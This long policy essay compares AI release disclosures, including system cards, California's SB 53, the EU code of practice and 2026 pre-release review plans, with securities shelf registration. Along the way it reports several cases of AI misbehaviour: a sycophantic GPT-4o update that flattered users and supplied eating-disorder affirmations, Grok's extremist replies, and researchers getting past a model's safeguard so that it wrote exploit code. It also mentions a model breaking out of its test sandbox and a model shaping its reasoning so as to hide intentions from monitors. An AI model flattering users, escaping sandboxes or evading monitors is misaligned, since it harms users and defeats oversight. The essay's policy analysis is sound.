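OpenAI's safety tests at the time dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide. No test that could delay a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk and were doing related research. The company went ahead with the launch because its numbers were good, despite a few experts' unease.

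OpenAI began the rollout on April 24 and completed it the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week but did not estimate how many of them the update had harmed.

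By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. Late that night it quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had fully withdrawn the update within five days of its first appearance, which is fast for most products but slow for one that people consult about their health.

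After the April update, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to stop a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional trial phase for some updates, and promised to give more weight to testing by hand. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it had included too little detail in its release notes. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

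At the time, OpenAI published system cards only for what it called big new launches, so this update had none. A card might not have helped, because a list of the tests OpenAI had run would have reassured readers. It would have been more useful to disclose that some expert testers had misgivings. A company selling bonds would have to consider whether such misgivings were material, and could be sued for omitting them. OpenAI had no comparable duty, and was not required to make the announcement it skipped.

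### Changed instructions for Grok, July 2025

OpenAI reduced its problem over a weekend by rewriting the model's instructions, but two episodes at xAI over the next few months showed that instructions can also cause problems. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt and began publishing its prompts.

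In a worse episode on July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized four days later and blamed an update to the software that prepares requests for Grok, which was separate from the language model itself. According to xAI, the update had for about 16 hours restored some old instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. As a result, Grok gave extremist replies to extremist posts. xAI removed the instructions and said it had reworked the system to prevent further abuse.

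Outsiders could check part of this. A few days earlier, xAI had added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from well-substantiated claims that were politically incorrect. It deleted the line on July 8. The restored instructions were not in the published prompt, so outsiders could not have spotted them beforehand.

Under Anthropic's 2024 test, Grok's effective compute had not risen, and the GPT-4o update would probably also have been too small to count. Anthropic wrote that test to catch new abilities, such as helping to make weapons, and a few lines of instructions are unlikely to teach a model those. Computing power is a reasonable rough guide to when such abilities might appear, but it is a poor guide to how a model treats its users, as is the number of lines changed. Any legal test of whether a developer has "substantially modified" a model has the same problem if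 "substantially" refers to the size of the change. OpenAI and xAI both made changes that looked minor and learned their effects only after the public was using them. They could have learned those effects earlier by testing the complete product, including its instructions, for the behavior that went wrong.

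## 2025 and 2026: laws that pair a standing safety framework with a report for each release

In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's card three weeks late. No law required either company to publish a card at release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to keep a public safety framework covering all their frontier models and to publish a report with each new one. This is the closest thing in current law to a base prospectus with supplements. Anthropic, which endorsed the law, said it required what Anthropic and other developers had already been doing voluntarily.

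### What SB 53 requires, and when

According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, the law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations therefore becomes a frontier model if its developer uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

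A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law defines this narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime largely by itself, or evading control. The flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025 would be hard to fit into this definition.

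The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

Developers must publish the transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must report basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and any other steps they took to follow the framework. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. Because the law requires only summaries, a document as short as the eight-page addendum for Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be enough.

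A developer releases a model ("deploys" it, in the statute) when it makes the model available to others for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. This definition would have made Google's 2025 explanation, that Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental, difficult to defend, because most people using the free Gemini app were not there to evaluate the model. OpenAI's reason for skipping a card was that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That would now depend on how much computing power went into training it, regardless of whether it was more intelligent than o3.

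Large developers also assess the risks of using their models internally, for example to write code or do research. They must send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose if they notify the office. The default schedule resembles that of a company's quarterly reports, but the public doesn't see the summaries because the law exempts them from public records requests. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

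### Each developer's own test for a modified model

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Section 22757.12(a)(6) instead requires each large developer to describe in its framework how it determines when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A company with a shelf registration makes a similar judgment about a "fundamental change", but under SEC rules, and investors can challenge that judgment in court.

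No California agency can settle the question by regulation. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" to the Legislature every year, beginning by January 1, 2027. Its task does not include the meaning of "substantially modified".

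The developers' own documents give little guidance. The phrase does not appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published to meet both California's and the European Union's rules. OpenAI promises to update a model's report if the basis for accepting its risks has been "materially undermined", for example by further training, a riskier use of the model or a serious incident. The promise covers only models subject to the EU's AI Act. Californians will probably benefit from the updates anyway, since OpenAI sells largely the same models in Europe and the United States.

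xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), written for SB 53, contains a declaration that it complies with the law. On updates, xAI wrote only that it "may publish" benchmark results when it makes major releases. In the next version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the company promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and lists events that may prompt smaller tests in between. Some of the wording is almost identical to OpenAI's. Developers have shared models to draw on, including an example framework that METR (2025) put in the public domain and based mainly on the EU's code of practice.

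Other developers' tests are in voluntary policies or proposals. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* suggested requiring a new card when a developer adds a "substantial and new capability" to an existing model. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared copies of Meta's framework and found that Meta had changed the framework's scope in March 2025 without giving the document a new version number. The table lists these tests alongside two from the voluntary policies of Anthropic and Google.

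| Developer | Document | What calls for a new assessment or report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | The basis for accepting the risks is "materially undermined" (EU models); "the release of an updated model" may prompt lighter tests |
| xAI | SB 53 framework, December 2025 | Benchmark results may follow "new major releases" |
| xAI | Framework, June 2026 | "The release of an updated model", a serious incident or a material change in risk may prompt smaller tests |
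| Anthropic | Proposal for a federal law, 2025 | A new model or a "substantial and new capability" |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, 2026 (voluntary) | A released model is "significantly more capable" than those already analyzed |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 (voluntary) | Regular tests, with extra ones after exceptional jumps in capability |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, as altered in March 2025 | The framework applies to models that exceed the current frontier, and no longer to those that match it |

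A developer that gives an update a new name will probably treat it as a new model and publish a report. The test therefore matters most for changes to a model that keeps its name, like the GPT-4o update. The developer has to decide whether such a change is substantial, and outsiders may not know that it has made a decision. Changes to a system prompt, like those that caused Grok's antisemitic posts, are even harder to fit into the law because they do not change the model's trained parameters. OpenAI's European test does cover changes in how it uses a model.

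A framework without a usable test may itself breach SB 53, which penalizes large developers for failing to publish a compliant document. xAI could reply that a list of trigger points describes its approach and that the law requires nothing more precise. But a customer could not predict from either xAI framework which of the next ten Grok updates would come with a report.

### Thirty days and a justification

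Every release report depends on the framework, so loosening the framework changes what all later reports mean. SB 53 lets a developer do this before telling the public. Suppose a developer raises its threshold for dangerous biological capabilities on March 1 and releases a model under the new threshold on March 10. It can wait until March 31 to publish the revised framework, though the release report might reveal the change earlier. In a bond offering, the issuer must file the supplement within two business days.

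When the revised framework appears, the developer has to justify the change but does not have to list what it altered. To test how much difference this makes, Zhu compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment, and checked whether a reader of the developer's own summary would have learned of each material change. For eight revisions that came with such a summary, the reader would have missed 252 of 392 material changes, or 64%. In about half of those cases, the developer mentioned the general subject but not what had happened to the particular commitment, and in the rest it mentioned neither.

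Most changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers did not clearly announce 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. For example, Google's threshold for automated AI research had referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)". Google dropped the figure and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

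These percentages depend on many judgments about what counts as material and as clearly announced. Zhu used language models for the first round of coding and for all independent checks, and no second person coded the documents. The models often disagreed about whether an announcement was clear or only partial, but replacing them changed the overall rate by only a few points. The difference between weakening and strengthening also appeared in seven of the eight revisions, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

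SB 53 does not seem to have improved matters much so far. The rate was 60% for three revisions made before January 2026 and 67% for five made after, but eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect. The law may even have lowered one standard. Microsoft used to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months, but changed this to at least every twelve, explaining that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

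In March 2026, Anthropic recorded in the changelog for its Frontier Compliance Framework that it had revised the risk tiers in all four categories to fit its "evolving threat models and capability assessments". This offers some justification, but Zhu found that Anthropic had removed the earlier versions from its website, so readers could not tell whether the new tiers were stricter. When Anthropic published the first version, it wrote that the law would prevent developers from quietly abandoning such commitments.

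xAI's revision of June 2026 is a plainer case. The December framework had two numerical conditions for releasing a model: it should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie less than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. The June version has neither. Zhu counted 44 material changes between the two and found no published explanation for any of them, although SB 53 was already in force.

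Zhu recommends requiring developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A redline, a marked-up copy showing all the edits, would meet most of this requirement with little effort. Anthropic already publishes one for most revisions of its voluntary policy, but not for the largest. Securities rules also let a newer statement replace an older one without mentioning the conflict, but investors can at least retrieve both documents from the SEC's archive.

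### No agency approves the report

Under SB 53, a developer can release a model as soon as it posts the transparency report. It does not file the report with an examiner, wait for comments or ask anyone to declare it effective. The safety framework takes effect in the same way, so every frontier developer in California already has the equivalent of automatic effectiveness.

Developers can avoid a waiting period on easier terms than companies selling securities. A company must pass tests of size, reporting record and past conduct before it can use an automatic shelf. In California, a developer can release a frontier model without waiting, whether it is the developer's first or twentieth, and can still do so after breaking the law. To copy the securities system in full, legislators would have to introduce a waiting period for some developers and exempt others.

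California's SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws together by their focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They will also register with the state, but registration identifies the developer without approving its models.

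Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Because the audits are annual, a developer need not finish one before each release.

The European Union comes closer to supervision. Its AI Act regulates general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the Act's computing threshold, so the regulator often knows about a model before its release. Under the code, developers give the Commission's AI Office a detailed Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business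 days later if it supplies an interim version.

The AI Office does not have to approve the report, and the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable. Europe therefore has automatic effectiveness too, but the regulator receives the documents, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. This resembles the SEC's review of periodic reports after a company has sold its securities, except that the Commission can remove the product from sale.

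| Regime | When the release report is due | What triggers a new or updated report | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Before or at release | A new or substantially modified frontier model | None required |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | On California's pattern | On California's pattern | Registration with the state |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | On California's pattern | On California's pattern | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
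| EU code of practice | To the AI Office by release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | A new model, or grounds to think the earlier case for accepting its risks is materially undermined; a check every six months for the most capable models | Independent evaluators in many cases; the AI Office can investigate |

Under the European code, the AI Office receives the detailed versions of developers' frameworks and reports, but developers have to publish summaries only when this is needed to address systemic risks. In California, the public gets the release report, and the confidential information the state receives mostly concerns incidents and internal use.

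### The EU's lighter duties for similar models

The EU code deals with updates in more detail than SB 53. A developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. Further training, access to new tools or a serious incident could cause this. If the developer caused the problem by deliberately changing the model, it must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

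Suppose a developer releases a model in March and retrains it in April, and the new version is much better at planning biological experiments. In California, the developer applies its own test for a substantial modification and, if the change qualifies, publishes a report at release. In Europe, the developer checks whether its March argument for the model's safety still holds. If that argument relied on the model being poor at such planning, the developer has to reassess the risk before releasing the April version. The European test is better because it depends on the reasons for thinking the model safe, not on the size of the change.

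For its most capable models, a developer also has to provide an updated report every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. OpenAI's framework makes exceptions if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the company plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. At the pace of releases in late 2026, the second exception could apply often.

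The last exception comes from Appendix 2.2 of the code. A developer applies it separately to each type of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, by comparing the new model with one whose risks it has already found acceptable. The new model qualifies if it meets these conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
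- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, behavior or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk.

A model that qualifies does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk. It still needs a Model Report, but the developer can refer to information it has already given the AI Office, much as a company incorporates earlier filings by reference.

The reference model must normally have gone through a full assessment, with its report delivered to the AI Office. This prevents small increases in capability from adding up unnoticed. Suppose a developer fully assesses model A, then releases the slightly more capable B as similarly safe, without a full assessment. If C is slightly more capable again, the developer must compare it with A to release it as similarly safe, and the two increases together may be too large. However, models already on the market when the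 code appeared in July 2025 can also serve as references without having gone through that process.

The condition on behavior could also exclude a model like Claude Sonnet 5, whose added risk came from its alignment rather than its abilities. This works only if the developer looks for such differences, because the code excludes a model based on differences its developer knows about, and quick capability tests alone may not reveal any.

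### The penalty for a false statement

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also forbids large developers from misleading the public about whether they are following their frameworks. Anthropic's 2025 proposal was narrower. It covered only statements about compliance with the framework, and gave developers 30 days to correct a violation.

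California's law excuses a developer that acted in good faith if its statement was reasonable in the circumstances. Section 11 gives a comparable defense to directors, underwriters and experts, but not to the company itself. California's defense is also easier to use, because the text does not explicitly require the developer to have investigated.

There is a case for this leniency, because it is scientifically difficult to judge whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, and a developer facing strict liability might publish only the minimum that SB 53 allows. The case is weaker for simple facts, such as whether the developer ran a test or what the model scored. An ordinary check would have caught OpenAI's incorrect statement that GPT-5-Codex beat o3 on every baseline safety test. A law could excuse reasonable judgments about risk and still hold developers strictly liable for errors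 in the results they report.

Only the Attorney General can sue over a false statement, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law does not specify whether each misleading sentence, card or release counts as a separate violation. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation would be 0.005% of that revenue. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the same company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $600 million, for breaking its obligations, which is about a tenth of what the underwriters in the WorldCom case paid.

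California's SB 53 bans false statements by all frontier developers, but its penalty clause covers only large ones. No one outside the developer has a strong reason to check the report. Section 11 of the Securities Act makes underwriters and auditors share responsibility for a prospectus. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it does not make those evaluators answerable for the report or require the chief executive to sign it.

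Members of the public cannot sue over violations of SB 53, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The Act leaves other law in place, so people harmed by a model could still try an ordinary negligence claim. They would have to prove much more than a Section 11 plaintiff, who need only show a material error. Employees can sue under the Act if they suffer retaliation for reporting dangers. Their reports may be the best source of information about false statements, because staff know which tests the company ran.

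SB 53 is stronger than securities law in one respect, because a large AI developer can be penalized for failing to comply with its own framework, while a company need not carry out every plan in its prospectus. In February 2026, a watchdog group made the first public accusation under the law, as Fortune (2026) reported. It claimed that OpenAI had broken the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The group could publicize its complaint but could not take it to court.

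### "Trust but verify"

SB 53 is based on the principle of "trust but verify", which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended. Under this approach, developers choose and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check the claims. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presented the law as a blueprint for using transparency to produce evidence.

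Critics think California's law, SB 53, relies more on trust in developers than on verification. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators had weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual third-party audits, safety procedures before training and a way to shut a model down completely. The law firm ZwillGen points out that SB 53 has none of these requirements. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, predicted that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

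Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the approach in their November 2026 report. They argue that legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they act late. A law that forces developers to disclose what they know gives legislators better evidence for the next one. They also identify choices California still has to make about who the law covers, how much detail a framework needs and how officials should sort through incident reports. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to organizations with a direct interest in the answers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

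The argument for gathering evidence is sound as long as the evidence is accurate. The report credits the approach with empowering government bodies to verify developers' claims, but SB 53 gives them few ways to do so. The state receives incident reports, summaries of internal risk and complaints from employees. It can sue, and developers must keep unredacted copies of their documents for five years. But the Act creates no program to test models or examine release reports, so officials will mostly check claims after something has made them suspicious. The Carnegie writers themselves want California to strengthen its evaluation system and do not regard SB 53 as final.

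California took a step in that direction in September 2026, when Newsom signed two further laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations to assess AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors with standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. In November, Newsom released recommendations that would go further by requiring independent testing during training, development and deployment, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports.

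Readers of a system card have to trust that the developer ran the tests it described, reported the results correctly and applied the same standard to each modified model. Auditors could check all three. But a yearly audit like the one Illinois will require would cover about five releases from a developer that ships a new model every ten weeks. If each card relies on the one before, a mistake in the first could be repeated in all five before an auditor sees it.

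## 2026: plans for review before release, and who might skip the wait

Automatic effectiveness is a privilege only if other companies have to wait. California's SB 53 does not require developers to get an agency's approval before releasing a model, so there was no wait to skip. In June 2026, however, the US government twice held up frontier models without a settled procedure for doing so. By December, officials and developers had proposed several kinds of regular review before release, most often lasting up to 30 days. If a review took the full 30 days, a company that upgrades its models every ten weeks would have a finished model waiting for more than 40% of each cycle. It would have an obvious reason to want the automatic effectiveness that the SEC gives well-known seasoned issuers (WKSIs), but none of the published plans offers an equivalent.

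### The June interventions

President Donald Trump kept review voluntary in his June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He told agencies to work with developers to design a framework. Developers could then show the government a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of cyberattack skills to decide which models were powerful enough. The order rules out using this framework to create a mandatory license or preclearance. BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm, notes that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had pushed for 14.

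On June 12, three days after the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. TechCentral reports that Amazon researchers had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to read a codebase and fix the flaws. The model found vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that less capable rival models could do the same. It restored access about two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules or protocol.

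*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on June 26 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, but only to around 20 organizations that the government had approved. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a limited preview at the government's request, and DW adds that the company did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". On July 8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted the restrictions. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had never needed permission and that companies alone decide when to release their models. Anthropic had reason to doubt this, because it had just lost two models overnight.

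### Plans for a regular review

On July 14, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposes replacing such improvised decisions with a standing body. It would be patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded regulator of US brokers, which the SEC supervises. The new body would set benchmark scores above which a model counts as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily let it review such models for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

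Later that week the journalists Eastland and Cook reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. The SEC would then have overseen both shelf registrations and, through the regulator, AI releases. Officials had not settled what the regulator would test, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

By late September, plans for a federally supervised body had stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the administration. The three companies therefore planned to set up their own body without government oversight. OpenAI had already confirmed the joint work, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The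 Standards Authority for Frontier AI would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its founders have not explained how it would enforce any of this.

Officials finished the framework for voluntary review on August 1 but showed it only to selected companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026), and the White House does not appear to have released it since.

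Trump then changed direction. On September 29 he and six companies signed a one-page voluntary accord that relies on the companies' own controls and on outside audits. Trump called this "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The signatories also agreed to embed outside experts who can raise the alarm. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, considers this an advance on a similar 2023 agreement. On December 3 the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these steps requires the companies to wait before releasing a model.

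Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the strictest of these systems. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to airplanes and proposed mandatory testing by a government agency or licensed private testers. The government could block or reverse a release. He extended the proposal to training and internal use on November 30, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. He also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help develop its successors. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait.

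Congress has not passed any of this. Democrats will hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January, but a bill needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, as 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* points out. California may move sooner. The state report that Governor Gavin Newsom released in November also recommends emergency shutdown orders, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on its recommendations from January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

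| Plan | Review before release | Status in early December 2026 | Updates to a model already reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House review framework | Voluntary, up to 30 days | Finished in August, apparently still unpublished | No rule in the June order; framework's terms unknown |
| Hassabis's standards body | Up to 30 days, voluntary at first and later compulsory | No federal body exists; developers are building their own | No rule |
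| Treasury-backed regulator under the SEC | Undecided | Stalled by September | Undecided |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | To follow its own testing standards | Launch planned by early 2027 | No rule announced |
| Amodei's proposed law | Compulsory tests, with power to block | Proposal only | New system card only after a material change in capability or safeguards (Anthropic's June framework) |

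### Updates under these plans

Most of the plans don't address new versions of a model that reviewers have already examined. Under Hassabis's plan, any version that met the benchmarks would presumably need its own review. If Gemini 4 Neon met them, Google would have had to hand it over by October 19 to release it on November 18 after a full 30 days. That is 18 days after Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon. An update that keeps the model's name, like the GPT-4o update of April 2025, might never reach the reviewers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) warns that certifying a system at one moment fails if the system changes before the next measurement.

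Anthropic has dealt with the question most directly. In its Advanced AI Framework, which gives the details behind Amodei's June essay, Anthropic (2026) proposes that developers publish a risk report every six months and that an independent evaluator publish a review of it. Between reports, a release would need a system card only if the model is materially more capable in a risk category than any covered model the developer has deployed before, or if it has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater capability.

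This is close to a shelf, but it has a weakness that Anthropic avoided in its own 2024 policy, which compared each model with the last one to have had a full assessment, so that small increases added up. Under this plan, the developer compares a new model with the most capable one already on the market, even if that one had no card. Three upgrades could each fall just short of a material increase and all be released without a card. The six-monthly report would cover their combined increase, but at a ten-week pace two or three releases would come before the report.

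### Why an established developer might skip the wait

The capacity argument is that reviewers have limited time and should spend it on models that can do something new. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American companies at the frontier at five to ten. If five of them each released a model every ten weeks, a review body would receive 26 a year and, at 30 days each, would have about two under review at any time. That seems manageable. If all five released models as fast as Google did in the autumn, about 12 would be under review at any time. The Council on Foreign Relations considers people who can test such models properly to be the scarcest resource.

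Waiting can also reduce safety. Claude Mythos 5.2 broke out of its test sandbox far less often than the version it replaced, so a 30-day review would have kept the worse model in use for another month. Kundu reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release* that the government's hold on GPT-5.6 in June covered Terra, a cheaper model that OpenAI said performed about as well as GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was already on the market, so if OpenAI was right, the delay protected the public from very little.

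The argument for relying on a developer's record is that a developer that has reported accurately on ten models will probably do so on the eleventh. Reviewers can concentrate on the problems such a developer reports, but they should check everything from a developer with a poor record.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give a broader reason to look at the developer, which is that computing power has become a poor guide to a model's capability. They want the law to cover companies that spend, for example, more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, instead of models trained with a certain amount of computing power. OpenAI's small o1-mini model outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics in 2024 but would almost certainly have fallen below the usual computing threshold. Lawmakers setting such a threshold would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or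 the computing used to generate training data. A threshold based on dangerous behavior would be worse, because a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for that behavior.

Some risks come from the developer rather than from a particular model. A developer may let a foreign government steal its methods, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the company's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug, by contrast, usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory. American law therefore regulates drugs individually, but regulates many financial firms as whole companies.

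This supports something like the "company registration" that an SEC advisory committee recommended in 1996, but not an exemption. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue about which developers the law should cover, but leave open how strictly it should treat them. Their comparison with banks suggests some caution, because if a developer's processes can fail overnight, its good record may be out of date by the time it releases the next model.

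### A good record and a different model

A new model can differ from the last in ways nobody planned. OpenAI tests how well its models can shape their written reasoning when told to, because a model that is good at this might hide its intentions from the people monitoring it. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 1.3% of the time, against 0.4% for GPT-5.5. The rate is still very low, but it tripled in one version, and nobody could have predicted that from the quality of OpenAI's earlier reports.

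Supporters of an exemption can answer that a developer's record helps predict whether it will notice and disclose such a change, even if the record cannot predict the change itself. A trusted developer could skip the wait only when its new model is close to one that reviewers have examined, and its record would be the reason to believe its claim that the two are similar. The European code of practice already reduces some duties for "similarly safe" models in roughly this way.

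That is a good answer, but it makes the privilege much narrower than a WKSI's. A WKSI can sell almost any security from its shelf without waiting. A trusted AI developer could skip review for Terra, if tests supported OpenAI's description of it, but not for Sol.

### Who checks the risk statements

The SEC could argue in 1982 and 2005 that analysts and investors read large companies' reports and that prices reflected what they found, but no price reflects the accuracy of a system card. Anthropic now has a share price, and its November listing valued it at $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim and colleagues. However, investors care about a false risk statement only if it might cost the company money. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, less than a millionth of that valuation.

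Frontier AI models probably get more outside scrutiny than many of the small companies that the SEC would now allow to use automatic shelf registration. Mowshowitz reads the cards for major models closely, and METR and the UK AI Security Institute test some models before release. But testers depend on access that companies grant at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

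Anthropic's framework would strengthen this check. An evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would see the unredacted risk report, test the most capable models and publish any disagreement. The government could rate evaluators and assign the best at random, so that developers could not choose a lenient one. To illustrate this danger, the Council on Foreign Relations cites credit rating agencies, which before the 2008 crisis were paid by the companies they rated.

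But Anthropic acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, similarly says that OpenAI's proposal for a federal law still largely lacks methods of measurement and institutions to apply them. By the time the SEC removed the wait in 2005, Congress had tightened the rules on periodic reports and auditors had been examining annual accounts for decades. An AI regulator that granted the exemption now would do so before such checks existed.

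### Harm to people who bought nothing

WorldCom's bondholders recovered at least part of their losses from the underwriters, but money cannot compensate people killed in an attack planned with a model's help.

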